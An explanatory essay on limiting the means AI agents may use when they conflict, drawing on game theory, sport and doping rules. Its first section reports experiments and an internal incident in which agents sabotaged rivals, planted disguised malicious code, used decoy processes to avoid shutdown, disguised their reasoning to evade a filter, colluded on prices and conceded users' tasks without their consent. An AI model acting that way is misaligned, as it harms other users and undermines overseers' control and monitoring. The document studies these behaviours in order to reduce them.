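# Limiting the means AI agents may use when they come into conflict

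## Conflict between AI agents and the case for limiting its means

AI agents are software systems that use large language models to carry out tasks by taking actions such as running commands on a computer, sending messages or placing orders. When several people run agents in the same place, or give them clashing instructions, the agents can work against one another. One response is to limit the means they may use. Each agent can still pursue its task, and even compete with others, but may not use certain methods, such as cutting off another agent's access to a shared machine. People have long limited their own conflicts in this way. Sports ban some blows and permit others, the law of war protects civilians without forbidding war, and competition law restricts how firms may fight for customers. Whether this approach can work for AI agents is an open question. The answer depends partly on engineering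 and partly on game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose.

### The shared-backend experiment

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), a report from the team that tests the company's Claude models for dangerous behaviour, describes a clear experimental case of such a conflict. The researchers started three copies of one Claude model, each on its own virtual machine (a simulated computer), and directed all three to a fourth machine, which ran a Python backend (the server side of an application). They told each copy to migrate the backend to a different programming language, one to Rust, one to Go and one to TypeScript. No copy knew at the start that the others existed. Each run lasted up to four hours, and the researchers did 120 runs for each model.

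Every model tested got into what Anthropic calls a turf war. The agents, which all had administrator rights on a shared machine, interpreted the interference they met as deliberate obstruction and began to sabotage each other while protecting their own work. They disabled each other's user accounts, wrote scripts that repeatedly searched for rival processes and shut them down, and planted malicious code disguised as another agent's. One agent, a copy of Mythos Preview, reasoned that it could use its administrator rights to shut the others out. It noted that this might harm real colleagues, and weighed that against an endless fight that would make the server unusable.

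The researchers sorted the outcomes into four kinds. A run ended by force if one agent locked the others out, in passivity if all agents but one refused to continue, and in a truce if every agent agreed to a resolution, whether by standing down or in some other way. The remaining runs never settled.

Most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or not at all, and dozens remained unresolved after four hours. Opus 4.8 and the more capable Mythos models mostly settled within two hours. Mythos 5, Anthropic's most capable model when it came out in June 2026, reached a truce in 98% of its runs. In the better endings, the agents worked out that their rivals were following contradictory orders and meant no harm. They removed their malicious code, left apologies in the notes that accompany code changes, explained the clash and asked a human to step in.

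However, the truce rate measures how runs ended and gives little information about what happened during them. In some runs with Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, one agent first won by force, then reversed the lockout and made peace. Anthropic concludes that models do not become more willing to cooperate as they get better at carrying out tasks, and that a more capable model can take forceful action sooner.

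Several Mythos 5 runs ended with the agents agreeing to a contest, in which they would compare how well the application performed in each language and let the winner have the codebase. This was a peaceful and rather ingenious way out of a deadlock over one server, but only a mixed success. The Rust agent proposed the contest after reasoning that Rust would probably win it, and reminded itself to be "careful not to be seen as metric shopping". The Go and TypeScript agents then conceded and dropped the migrations their users had asked for. The commentary *The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* (2026) concludes that "The truce succeeded, but the delegation failed", since two of the three users lost what they wanted in a deal they had no part in.

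None of this shows how often such fights start. The researchers deliberately assigned contradictory tasks and gave the agents administrator rights, and *The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* says these two conditions rarely occur together in ordinary use. But at least one similar fight broke out without anyone planning it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the safety documentation for Mythos 5, describes a case found while monitoring the company's internal traffic. Several Mythos 5 agents were working on mathematics problems. They had not been given opposing goals, but they came into conflict because a fault in the setup sometimes placed them in the same directory, where they shared files, utilities and a request quota. Many shut down the agents they shared with, and used misleading process names and decoy processes to avoid being shut down themselves. Some also disguised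 the vocabulary of their reasoning because they wrongly believed a keyword filter was killing their processes. Anthropic found one such instance and rated the behaviour very rare.

### Agents, principals and conflict

An *agent* is an AI system that pursues a task by taking actions, and its *principal* is the person or organisation on whose behalf it acts. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) observe in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* that most existing systems assume a single principal, whose instructions are the only source of authority. That assumption causes no trouble when an agent works alone. But in the backend experiment, each agent had one set of instructions and no guidance on what it owed the other two agents' users.

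An agent's *action space* is the set of all actions open to it in a given situation. It depends on the agent's surroundings as much as on the model. In Anthropic's experiment, an agent could lock a rival's account because the researchers had granted administrator rights. Without those rights, the same model with the same goal would have fewer actions available.

Agents are in *conflict* when they pursue goals that cannot all be met and act against each other's success. Three agents that each want the same backend written in a different language have incompatible goals, but they come into conflict only when they start to undo each other's work. Goals that seem unrelated can also be incompatible if they require the same resource. *ClashBench* (2026) tests AI agents on 268 cases in which a new task needs a resource that another task already holds.

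This sense of "conflict" is a little narrower than the usual one in research on groups of AI systems. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) uses "miscoordination" for agents that share a goal and still fail to cooperate, "conflict" for any failure of cooperation between agents with different goals, and "collusion" for cooperation where people want competition. In one Anthropic test of collusion, agents playing rival sellers in a pricing game agreed on minimum prices by the third round. The narrower sense of "conflict" leaves out a good deal of waste. In another Anthropic test, agents that could not communicate sent 2.4 million requests to a shared job queue, and the system accepted 117. Each agent was only trying to get its own jobs through. A limit on means could still help there, but an agent that sets out to stop another is the harder problem.

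### An argument in five premises

People who want to reduce the harm from such conflicts can act before they begin, while they run, or after they end.

Preventing a conflict means removing its cause. *The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* suggests that in the backend experiment, a central program with real authority could have settled on one language before work began. Hammond and colleagues list more ambitious research on prevention, covering trust between agents and training them to be cooperative. Limiting the means leaves the cause in place. The three agents keep their contradictory tasks, but none of them can lock an account or stop a process that belongs to another. The last step is to repair the damage by restoring backups, reversing changes, or obtaining compensation from whoever is liable.

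A sensible operator would do all of these, since they fail in different circumstances. Prevention requires that somebody foresee the clash, and nobody foresaw the fight among the agents working on mathematics. Repair is no use against harm that nobody can undo, such as the release of a secret. A ban on locking other users' accounts, by contrast, applies to any quarrel on the machine. Whoever imposes it need not know in advance what the quarrel will be about, and need not decide which side is in the right. This makes limits on means attractive as a basis for safety. Whether they can bear that weight depends on five premises:

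1. Some conflict between AI agents will persist, whatever their designers do to prevent it.
2. Most of the serious harm in these conflicts comes from means that people can describe in advance.
3. Agents denied those means will not do comparable harm by others.
4. Operators and authorities can enforce the limits on agents that would gain by breaking them.
5. The limits do not make conflict so much more frequent or severe that they cancel the gain.

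The case for limiting the means AI agents may use in conflict depends on several assumptions, all of which must hold. If agents always found a peaceful settlement, there would be nothing to limit. If the harmful means were too various to list, or if agents simply switched to unlisted ones, a ban would prevent very little harm. Without enforcement, a ban would restrain only the agents that were already willing to restrain themselves. Even a ban that works could lead to more conflict, because an agent that risks less by fighting may fight more readily.

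### Why rational agents fight

One objection to expecting persistent conflict between AI agents is that fighting is wasteful, and an intelligent agent should see that. Political scientists have worked on the same objection in the study of war. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, starts from the fact that war brings losses to both sides, so both would have done better to adopt the eventual settlement at the outset. An explanation of war therefore has to show what stopped the two sides from finding a bargain that both preferred, not just that a state might expect to gain from fighting.

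A simple example shows why such a bargain normally exists. Suppose two agents contest 100 hours of machine time. If they fight, each has an even chance of winning all of it but loses the equivalent of 10 hours either way. Fighting is worth 40 hours to each on average (half of 100, less 10), so both do better with any split that gives each more than 40. More generally, suppose the first agent wins with probability *p*, and fighting sets the first agent back by *a* and the second by *b*, as fractions of the prize. If both care only about the average result, both prefer a deal to a fight whenever the deal gives the first agent a share between *p* − *a* and *p* + *b*, a range of width *a* + *b*.

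Fearon identifies two mechanisms that can keep rational parties from reaching a deal inside that range. One is private information. Each side knows things about its own strength and resolve that the other does not, and has a reason to misstate them to get better terms.

The same example shows how this leads to a fight. The second agent may have a hidden advantage, such as a password unknown to the first, that would raise its chance of winning to 80%. Fighting would then be worth 70 hours to it, and it would refuse anything less. The first agent can avoid any risk of a fight by offering 70 hours and keeping 30. It can also offer a little over 40. If the second agent has no hidden advantage, it accepts, and the first agent keeps nearly 60 hours. Otherwise they fight, which is worth only 10 hours to the first agent. As long as the first agent puts the chance of a hidden advantage below 60%,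 the low offer gives it more hours on average, even though it risks a fight that both would rather have avoided. The second agent cannot remove the uncertainty by announcing that it has an advantage, because it would make the same announcement if it had none.

This probably affects some AI agents more than others. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein applies the bargaining model to conflict between humans and AI, and expects information failures to be especially likely because people have difficulty measuring AI capabilities and interpreting AI systems. Copies of one model are in a better position to predict each other. Agents from rival companies, whose developers keep the details secret, are closer to the situation Goldstein describes.

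The other mechanism is an inability to commit. A deal that would leave both sides better off can still fail if one of them would gain by breaking it later and nobody can enforce it. A state that expects its neighbour to grow stronger may attack now, because the neighbour cannot credibly promise not to use that strength later. In the backend experiment, an agent that offered to stand down while it still held administrator rights could have resumed locking accounts an hour later, and the other agents had only its promise that it would not.

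Some prizes seem hard to bargain over because they can't be divided, and a backend that each agent wants written in a different language looks like one of them. Fearon gives indivisibility less weight as an explanation because the parties can usually compensate the loser, take turns or draw lots. The contest that the Mythos 5 agents invented served much the same purpose as drawing lots. But drawing lots ends a dispute only if the loser abides by the result, so the parties still face the commitment problem.

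Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni (2022), in *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?*, applied this analysis to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with broadly human abilities. In the same series, Clifton's *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* adds miscoordination to Fearon's mechanisms, using the word in a different sense from Hammond and colleagues. Two agents may each commit in advance to accept only certain settlements and to punish anything else, while guessing what the other will insist on. If they guess badly, their commitments are incompatible, even though each acted sensibly on what it knew. A greater ability to make binding commitments can increase this danger.

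Clifton also considers agents that do not mind conflict. A spiteful agent counts its rival's losses as gains, and an unforgiving one would rather punish forever than accept a settlement it dislikes. Clifton thinks the extreme forms are unlikely, but milder ones still shrink the range of acceptable deals. Training could produce them if it selects agents for beating their opponents, because an agent can raise its relative score by hurting a rival more than it hurts itself.

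### Whether capable agents will settle

The opposing view, that agents will overcome these obstacles as they become more capable, has some merit. Clifton describes techniques that no state has had. An agent could let its counterpart inspect a copy of it until the counterpart was satisfied about its commitments. The two could exchange copies that examine each other and send back only the information a bargain requires, so neither side exposes a weakness. They could also build a joint successor whose goal is to carry out their treaty.

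Copies of Mythos 5 reached a truce in all but two or three of 120 runs, even though they had contradictory orders and full power to hurt one another. Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 had mostly failed the same test. On this evidence, conflict between agents could be a flaw of immature models that better ones will not have.

The 98% figure is too weak to support that reading. The agents in each run were copies of one model, and Anthropic notes that such copies behave much more alike than people would in the same situation. Three near-identical agents should therefore find it easier to agree on a compromise, but they can just as easily all make the same mistake. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if neither does than if both do, Anthropic's agents all defected at the same time even though they could talk to each other.

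Agents in wider use will come from many developers, whose models do not all treat other agents the same way. Compassion in Machine Learning's *Coercion and deception in AI-to-AI management* (2026) tests how an AI manager responds when a subordinate AI refuses a task. The results split clearly by developer, and managers running on Anthropic's models neither made threats nor fabricated success. Managing a stubborn subordinate differs from competing with a rival on a shared server, but the split is still a good reason not to assume that a truce rate from three Claudes would hold among agents from different developers.

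If agents sabotage each other for an hour before agreeing to a truce, they do little harm when the damage is limited to stopped processes on a test machine. But Hammond and colleagues report that groups of advanced agents already trade million-dollar assets and recommend actions to commanders in battle, and they expect agents to spread to energy management and transport networks. An agent that wins by force in these settings may do harm that a later apology cannot undo.

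The more elaborate techniques may also come too late. Clifton points out that agents could become able to start destructive conflicts well before they can inspect one another or design trustworthy successors. An agent under pressure from rivals may not have time for a more transparent design. Partial progress could even do harm, because agents have more reason to make threats when those threats are more credible. Even complete openness does not eliminate the risk that two agents commit themselves before either knows what the other has done. But fallback commitments, which specify how to bargain if the first ones clash, would reduce the damage.

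Even if agents learned to settle every dispute among themselves, their principals would still have given them incompatible instructions. The bargaining model assumes that parties may trade away part of what they want, but an agent acting for someone else often has no authority to do so, which leaves it little room to settle if it follows its instructions. If a user has asked for Go, the agent cannot accept Rust on the user's behalf just because Rust won a speed test. As Hammond and colleagues stress, aligning each agent with its own principal does not prevent conflict when the principals' interests diverge.

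The best response is to stop and refer the clash to the people concerned, as many of Anthropic's agents did. That works when the principals answer in time and would rather agree than win. Colleagues who have accidentally ordered three versions of one backend will usually be glad to sort it out, but rival traders, bidders at an auction and opposing litigants want their agents to oppose each other. Better bargaining between agents cannot end conflicts that the principals intend to have, so the first premise holds even if the optimists are right about capable agents.

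## What a limit on means is, and how sport uses it

A *limit on means* is a rule that leaves an agent's goal unchanged but forbids some ways of pursuing it. The agent may still do anything else that serves its task.

Operators can restrict agents in other ways too, and sport has examples of each.

| Limit on | Example on a shared server | Example in sport |
|---|---|---|
| Means | No agent may disable another user's account | A boxer may not kick |
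| Goals | No agent may try to change the backend's language | A badminton pair may not try to lose |
| Resources | Each agent gets ten hours of machine time | A Formula One team may spend only a set sum each season |
| Targets | No agent may touch the payroll database | A boxer may not hit below the belt |
| Tempo | No agent may send more than ten commands a minute | A basketball team must shoot within 24 seconds |

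A limit on goals settles the dispute itself by denying a principal the goal it set. Such limits are rare in sport, which needs people who want to win, but officials at the 2012 Olympics disqualified four badminton pairs for losing on purpose to get an easier draw. A limit on resources restricts how much an agent can do but not what it does, so an agent with ten hours of machine time may use all ten for sabotage. A limit on targets can protect a payroll database against every method, including methods nobody has thought of, but it protects only the targets it covers. A limit on tempo allows every action but spaces them out.

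These kinds of limit overlap. The rule "Do not stop a process that belongs to another user" names both an act and a class of targets, and the command that stops a process is harmless when an agent uses it on its own. Limits on resources, targets and tempo are all limits on means in a loose sense, since they all rule out some ways of reaching the goal. Distinguishing them is still useful because they leave different gaps.

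### Why players accept worse means

The standard account of why people accept such limits in sport comes from the philosopher Bernard Suits. In *The Elements of Sport* (1973), he finds four elements in every game. The first is a "pre-lusory" goal (from the Latin *ludus*, game), which people can describe without mentioning the game, such as crossing a line ahead of other runners. The second is the means that players may use. The third is the constitutive rules, which forbid the most efficient means of reaching the goal. For example, a boxer may not shoot an opponent to keep him down for a count of ten, and a runner may not cut across the infield. The fourth is the attitude of the players, who accept the rules just so that the game can take place. Suits also defines playing a game more briefly, as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles".

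The rules of a game can be so loose that winning is trivial, or so tight that winning is impossible. Suits's example of rules that are too tight is a race in which runners may not leave the track and the finish line is somewhere off it. Limits on agents can be too tight in the same way. If they exclude every workable route to the goal, they amount to a limit on the goal.

Most of Suits's account carries over to AI agents, but the players' attitude does not. He describes a man, Smith, who wants to travel from A to C to hear a concert. The quickest way is through B, which is safe, but a rule forbids it. Smith grudgingly complies and tries to get the rule revoked. Jones is also going to C, but he wants to keep the rule because he is in a race to reach C without passing through B. An agent with a backend to migrate is in Smith's position. Its goal is the result and not the contest, so the existence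 of a rule gives it no reason to take the longer way. Even the Mythos 5 agents that set up a performance contest did so to decide who got the codebase.

A person may also keep to a limit for reasons outside the activity it governs. In *What Is a Game?*, Suits (1967) imagines a man who sees one professor about to murder another. The man has a loaded pistol, but he is committed to a rule against killing, so he tries to wrest the attacker's weapon away and arrives too late. Like a golfer, he pursues his goal only by permitted means, but a golfer follows the rules in order to play golf. Developers can try to train an agent to have commitments like this man's. If that fails, somebody has to make the banned act impossible or penalize it.

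An agent's reason for obeying matters most where a rule has a gap. In another of Suits's examples, a man is inside a labyrinth with paper walls. If he only wants to get out without damaging the walls, he will accept a lift from a friend in a helicopter. If he wants to solve the labyrinth, he will refuse the lift, even though it would leave the walls intact. People who write rules for agents should expect them to act like the man who only wants to get out, and to use means that the rules don't forbid.

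Keen players exploit gaps as well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Sport* (2020) recounts an 1887 baseball game between Louisville and Brooklyn. Reddy Mack of Louisville crossed home plate and then obstructed the Brooklyn catcher so that a teammate could score. The rules barred only base runners from interfering with fielders, and Mack was no longer a base runner once he had scored. The umpire called the teammate out anyway, and baseball's rule-makers later changed the rule to match his call. Incomplete rules can work in sport partly because an official can stop play and rule according to the game's purpose, but agents on a server have no such official unless someone provides one.

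*The Rules of the Game*, an excerpt from Suits's *The Grasshopper*, also shows what happens when players respect nothing except enforcement. Two retired generals, Ivan and Abdul, break every rule they can without being detected or punished. They play golf with radar-controlled balls, and Abdul hires two men to raise and lower the tennis net. This works well for a time. Then, in a chess match, Ivan moves his queen illegally, Abdul pockets it, and after a few more rounds of this they fight. The story is a useful caricature. Neither general could win by evading the rules for long because the other copied or countered each trick, and they had no referee whose verdict both had to accept.

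Sport is a poor model for safety in one respect, because many of its rules protect only the contest. Suits describes a racing driver, Mario Stewart, competing under a rule that disqualifies any car that leaves the track. A child crawls into his path, and Mario runs over the child rather than swerve. Suits uses the story to argue that Mario is still playing the game, since he has broken none of its rules. The story also shows that obeying all the rules of a contest may not protect bystanders at all, and in this case the rule even penalized swerving to avoid the child. Limits for agents therefore have to protect people outside the conflict and give way when obeying them would cause greater harm.

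### When breaking a rule still gets the result

Some rules define an activity, and others regulate an activity that would exist without them. The rule about how a knight moves helps define chess, while a speed limit regulates driving. The difference affects what someone gains by breaking the rule. Someone who lies about a golf score may get the trophy but has not won at golf, as Suits points out, whereas a driver who speeds still arrives early. Limits on agents mostly work like speed limits, because an agent building a backend in Rust still ends up with one if it breaks the rules by locking out its rivals.

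Philosophers of sport also use "regulative" for rules about how play restarts after a breach and how the offender is penalized. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Graham McFee has questioned whether rules can be sorted cleanly into the two groups. A footballer who handles the ball once to stop a counterattack commits a foul and the game goes on, but if all the players handled the ball constantly, they would no longer be playing football.

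An operator has some power to move the line, since it depends partly on how people treat a breach. The people who ordered the backend could refuse any migration that an agent completed after locking out the other agents, and restore the old code. The agent would then gain nothing from the breach, much as a disqualified runner loses the win. This works only for results that somebody can withdraw.

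### Refused moves and punished fouls

A chess server checks each move before it changes the position. If a player drags a knight along a diagonal, the piece goes back to its square and the game continues. This is a *hard limit*, which makes the banned action impossible. On a wooden board, a player can make the same illegal move, and somebody has to notice it. Under the international rules, a player's first illegal move gives the opponent two extra minutes, and a second normally loses the game. Over the board, then, the same rule relies on a *sanction*, a penalty that follows a detected breach.

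Football relies heavily on sanctions. Nothing prevents a defender from tripping a forward, so the referee has to see the foul, identify the culprit and impose a penalty. Players can therefore decide that a foul is worth the penalty. Suits recognises that it can be tactically correct to break a rule with a fixed penalty, such as some in hockey. A player who commits this kind of strategic foul accepts the penalty in exchange for an advantage.

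In the 2010 World Cup quarter-final between Uruguay and Ghana, the score was level in the last minute of extra time when Luis Suárez of Uruguay stopped a goal-bound header on the line with his hands. The referee sent him off and awarded Ghana a penalty kick. If Suárez had obeyed the rule, Uruguay would almost certainly have lost. Players miss about one penalty in four, and a shoot-out is roughly an even contest, so the foul gave Uruguay about a 12% chance of going through. Ghana missed, and Uruguay won the shoot-out. Losing Suárez with seconds left barely hurt Uruguay in that match, though he also missed the semi-final. The referee saw the offence and applied the rules correctly, but Uruguay still gained from the foul.

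Someone on the website AskPhilosophers asked how such fouls differ from blood doping, since the rules penalize both but only the doper is considered a cheat. One difference is that a basketball player usually fouls in full view, and the free throws settle the matter. A doper relies on concealment and, if caught, is usually stripped of the result and banned from competing.

Anyone who sets a penalty for agents needs to decide whether an agent may break the rule as long as it accepts the penalty. This can be acceptable for a request quota, because it does little harm if an agent sometimes decides that extra requests are worth the charge. But a fixed charge for disabling a colleague's account would in effect permit sabotage whenever an agent decided it was worth the charge.

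### Doping and the Enhanced Games

Hard limits can block only actions that pass through the system enforcing them. A chess server cannot stop a player from consulting a chess program on a second computer. No sports authority can make it impossible to inject testosterone, so the ban on doping depends on detecting violations.

Laboratories found banned substances in 0.80% of the 288,865 samples they analysed in 2023, up from 0.77% the year before, according to World Anti-Doping Agency figures in AthleticsAfrica's *WADA publishes 2023 Testing Figures Report*. These figures show how often testers catch someone, which is a poor guide to how many athletes dope. *India tops world body's doping numbers again* (Srivastava, 2025) reports that 3.6% of the samples tested by India's anti-doping agency in 2024 were positive, against 0.2% of China's. Chinese athletes may dope less, but the countries may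 also differ in whom they test or in how well athletes evade detection. In weightlifting, positive findings fell from 28 in 2023 to 14 in 2024 and seven in 2025, according to the sport's international federation (IWF, 2026). More lifters took tests in 2025 than in 2024, so the latest fall probably reflects less doping, though better concealment could also explain it.

A ban of this kind also needs a rule against avoiding detection. The American sprinter Fred Kerley cannot compete in mainstream athletics until 2027 because he missed three drug tests in 12 months (Medical Independent, 2026). His offence was missing the tests, so nobody had to prove that he had taken anything. A similar rule for AI agents would forbid switching off logs or disguising a process, whatever the agent was trying to hide.

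Kerley went on to race at the first Enhanced Games, which had dropped the ban. The event took place in Las Vegas on 24 May 2026, with 42 athletes, $250,000 for each win and bonuses of up to $1 million for beating a world record. Athletes could take drugs that mainstream sport forbids, but only substances approved by the US Food and Drug Administration (DW, *Enhanced Games*, 2026). Heroin and cocaine remained off limits, and athletes needed medical supervision (Verfassungsblog, 2026).

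Most competitors used the freedom to take drugs. Among those who took them in the organisers' eight-week preparation, 91% used testosterone and 79% used human growth hormone, according to *Inside the Enhanced Games* (Farrant, 2026). Marathon Handbook's *Nine in Ten Enhanced Games Athletes Used Testosterone* counted only four athletes who planned to compete without drugs. Yet Front Office Sports' *Clean Athletes Stole the Show at the Enhanced Games* (2026) reports that three athletes who said they were drug-free won their events: Kerley and Tristan Evelyn in the 100-metre sprints, and Hunter Armstrong in the 50-metre backstroke. Kerley's time of 9.97 seconds was well outside his personal best of 9.76, according to *Enhanced Games 2026* (Mata, 2026).

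Only the Greek swimmer Kristian Gkolomeev beat a world record, swimming the 50-metre freestyle in 20.81 seconds against the official record of 20.88. He also wore a type of suit banned in swimming, so we can't tell from his time how much the drugs contributed. The organisers counted 14 personal bests by 12 athletes, all of them swimmers and weightlifters, according to AP's *Kerley runs 9.97 at Enhanced Games*.

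All this is weak evidence about what the drugs do, because each swimming race had only four entrants and the athletes chose whether to take any. Kagan Ducker, an exercise scientist at Curtin University whom Farrant quotes, says researchers do not know the effects of many banned substances because the ban makes them harder to study.

The case for the ban does not depend on large gains. Michael Cepic, chairman of the Central European Anti-Doping Organization, told DW that if one swimmer breaks a record on one tablet a day, the next will need two, and so on until their bodies fail. When each dose only offsets a rival's, the ranking stays much the same and everyone's health is worse. One evening in Las Vegas cannot test a prediction about years of escalation. But the shared-backend agents, which kept shutting down each other's processes, escalated in a similar way within hours.

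Audiences also want sport to have limits. Bangor University's *The Enhanced Games set out to transform sport* (2026) argues that the idea of a level playing field, even if partly a fiction, gives Olympic results their stakes. Shares in the company behind the Enhanced Games closed at $9.70 on the day it went public and stood at $5.36 after the event, Front Office Sports reports, though investors may have had other reasons to sell. Sport earns its money from people who care how a result came about, whereas someone who orders a backend written in Go mostly cares whether it works.

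### Two contests with machine players

Machines have competed under limits on means without needing to value the contest. DARPA, the US military's research agency, held the final of its Cyber Grand Challenge in August 2016. Seven automated systems searched a set of programs for flaws, repaired their own copies and attacked their rivals' copies, with no human help during play. The programs ran on an operating system DARPA had made for the competition.

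A program gets services from its operating system through system calls. Linux has more than 300, while DARPA's system had only seven, which let a program end itself, send data, receive data, wait for data, claim memory, release memory and get random numbers. No call opened a file or started another program, so an attacker who took over a rival's program could not get any further into the system. Attackers scored by proving that they could control the program or read a secret from its memory. The winning entry, Mayhem, earned its makers $2 million.

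This was an almost pure hard limit, and it allowed all-out attack with no damage outside the contest. DARPA could impose it because the agency had commissioned programs written specially for those seven calls. But an agent that migrates a backend needs to open files, use a network and start other programs, and it can also use each of those abilities for sabotage.

DeepMind limited how fast AlphaStar, its program for playing the strategy game StarCraft II, could act. In matches that DeepMind showed in January 2019, AlphaStar beat two professional players 5–0 each. It was allowed at most 50 actions in any five seconds, with lower average rates over longer periods, and the software ignored actions beyond the cap. AlphaStar's average rate was lower than its opponents', but players objected that it could still issue bursts of fast, precise commands in the fights that decided a game. DeepMind then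 tightened the cap to 22 actions in any five seconds. Later that year, AlphaStar was rated above 99.8% of ranked human players under the new limit.

DeepMind wanted the cap so that people could compare AlphaStar's strategy with a human's. Training rewarded only winning, and AlphaStar kept to the cap because it had no way around it. The dispute over bursts also shows that a limit on speed has to apply over the short intervals in which a fight is decided. An hourly quota of commands on a server would do little good if an agent could disable every rival account in the first second.

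### Stopping, slowing and outbidding a rival

Suppose an operator adopts the rule "no agent may stop a process that belongs to another principal". This clearly forbids shutting down a rival's process, which may destroy unsaved work. It is less clear whether the rule forbids pausing the process. Linux has one signal that ends a process and another that suspends it with its memory intact, so that it can resume where it left off. Pausing is milder, but a paused process makes no progress and may lose its network connections. If the agent never lets it resume, the rival is no better off than after a shutdown.

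Lowering a process's priority can slow it without stopping it. Two busy processes with default priority normally get half each of a single processor core. Under the weights that Linux has long used, moving one of them to the lowest priority cuts its share to about 1.4%, so work that would have taken an hour takes about 35 hours. An agent with administrator rights can do much the same without touching the rival's process, by giving its own process the highest priority, which leaves the rival about 1.1%.

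Outbidding has the harshest result but is the easiest to defend. If a provider rents a machine to the highest bidder, an agent that offers more can end its rival's use of the machine completely. But the agent has paid the owner on terms the rival's principal also accepted, and most people would call that fair competition. A principal who wants less outbidding can cut the agent's budget, which is a limit on resources.

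A rule that names particular commands is too narrow, since it may miss pausing and will miss an agent that raises its own priority. A rule against depriving a rival of machine time is too broad, because it forbids outbidding and perhaps even starting a job on a busy machine. A better rule would forbid an agent from changing whether or how fast another principal's process runs, except through a procedure the machine's owner has set up for sharing it. This would rule out stopping, pausing and both changes of priority, but allow outbidding. Applying it requires a record of which process belongs to whom, and an owner who has decided how to share the machine. With those in place, the second premise, that people can describe the harmful means in advance, looks plausible for a single server.

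## When taking options away makes conflict less harmful

A ban on stopping other users' processes makes each clash on a server less damaging, but it could also make clashes more common. The fifth premise is that any increase in clashes does not cancel the gain. Game theory has examples where it does and examples where it doesn't, and shows fairly precisely what distinguishes them.

### Removing defection from the prisoner's dilemma

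A game, in the mathematical sense, consists of players, the actions each can take, and a numerical payoff to each player for every combination of actions. The payoff accounts for everything the player cares about. In this prisoner's dilemma, "defect" could mean sabotaging the other agent's work and "cooperate" could mean leaving it alone. Each cell lists A's payoff first.

| | B cooperates | B defects |
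|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A defects** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

A gets 1 more by defecting than by cooperating, whatever B does, so defection *strictly dominates* cooperation. The same holds for B, so both defect and each gets 1. This outcome is a *Nash equilibrium*, meaning neither player can do better by changing only its own action.

In *Changing the Game*, Eshaghi Gordji, Abounoori and Berahman (2026) remove defection from both players' options, so both cooperate and each gets a payoff of 3. A fine of more than 1 for defecting would work as well here.

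The ban has a clearer advantage when a game has several equilibria. In another of their examples, two players get 3 each if both keep an old way of working and 5 each if both adopt a new one, but a player that switches alone gets 1. If both start with the old way, a bonus of less than 2 for switching isn't enough to make either player switch, whereas banning the old way forces both to. This assumes that players stay at the equilibrium they start in as long as it remains an equilibrium.

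Both deletions apply to both players. If only A loses the option to defect, B still defects, and A gets 0 instead of 1. An operator who controls the whole server can restrict every agent at once. Agents on machines with different owners may have no such operator, and would have to give up their options themselves.

### Giving up options in turn

*Disarmament Games* (Deng and Conitzer, 2017) studies players who take turns making binding promises not to use certain actions before a game starts. Once a player gives up nothing on its turn, all the players play the game with the actions that remain.

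In the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, A gives up nothing because it foresees that if it gave up defection, B could keep the option to defect and get a payoff of 4. Deng and Conitzer then add a third action, "painful", which hurts both sides.

| | B cooperates | B defects | B plays painful |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 | 0.1, 0 |
| **A defects** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| **A plays painful** | 0, 0.1 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0, 0 |

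Defection still dominates, so without promises both players get 1. Suppose A gives up defection. If B keeps it, A's best reply to B's defection is now the painful action, which leaves both with 0.5. If B also gives it up, cooperation becomes the best choice for both players whatever the other does, and both get 3. B therefore gives up defection too, so A can safely go first.

The general test uses a player's *security level*, the most it can guarantee itself however the other plays. A sequence of promises is stable if, at every step, the player whose turn it is cannot guarantee itself more by stopping than it will get at the end. In the ordinary dilemma, once A has disarmed, B can guarantee itself 4, more than the promised 3. With the painful action available to A, B can guarantee itself only 0.5.

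So an action that nobody would use in the original game makes the agreement possible. This complicates banning harmful means one at a time. If an operator removed the painful action first and left the agents to deal with defection by themselves, they would be back in the ordinary dilemma with a payoff of 1.

Finding a workable sequence is hard in large games. A player with 10 actions can choose among 1,023 sets of actions to keep, and a player with 50 actions has more than a thousand trillion. Deng and Conitzer prove that deciding whether promises can lead to a given outcome is *NP-complete*, even with three rounds of promises. A proposed sequence can be checked quickly, but most computer scientists believe that no method of finding one is fast on every large game. This is a worst-case result, and a game as small as the one above can still be solved.

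Cooperation is much easier to reach when players can make partial promises. Suppose each player in the ordinary prisoner's dilemma can promise to defect with at most a certain probability. If A defects with probability *p* and B with probability *q*, A's average payoff is 3 + *p* − 3*q*. When A lowers its probability by 0.1, A loses 0.1 and B gains 0.3, so a series of small mutual cuts benefits both players. If both lower their probability of defecting from 1 to 0.5, each player's average payoff rises from 1 to 2.

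A player who knows it is making the final cut gets nothing in return, so it would refuse, and then the cut before that would go unrewarded too. Deng and Conitzer solve this with a public coin toss after every step, which ends the promises with some small probability, so nobody knows which step is the last. With a 10% chance of stopping each time, both players are willing to halve their limits at every turn. Their general result is a *folk theorem*, game theorists' name for a proof that almost any reasonable outcome can be an equilibrium. For any pair of average payoffs that the original game can produce and that gives each player more than its security level, some sequence of partial promises leads to an equilibrium at least that good for both.

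A promise about probabilities is hard to verify, but the same mathematics applies to quantities, such as the share of an agent's computing budget that it may use to obstruct others.

In practice, people often give up a tool rather than a single action, which removes many actions at once. An agent that surrenders administrator rights can no longer lock accounts, stop processes or change priorities. *Disarmament Games with Resources* (Deng and Conitzer, 2018) therefore lets players remove resources. In its example, each player has two resources, *x* and *y*. Using *x* raises the user's payoff by 1 and lowers the other player's payoff by 2, while using *y* only lowers the other player's payoff by 2. Without promises, the best the players can expect is that both use *x* and get −1 each. But player A can give up *x*, then player B can give up both resources, and finally A can give up *y*, which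 leaves both at 0. If B refuses at its turn, A can still punish it by using *y*, and B gets −1 at best. The threat is believable because using *y* does not lower A's own payoff.

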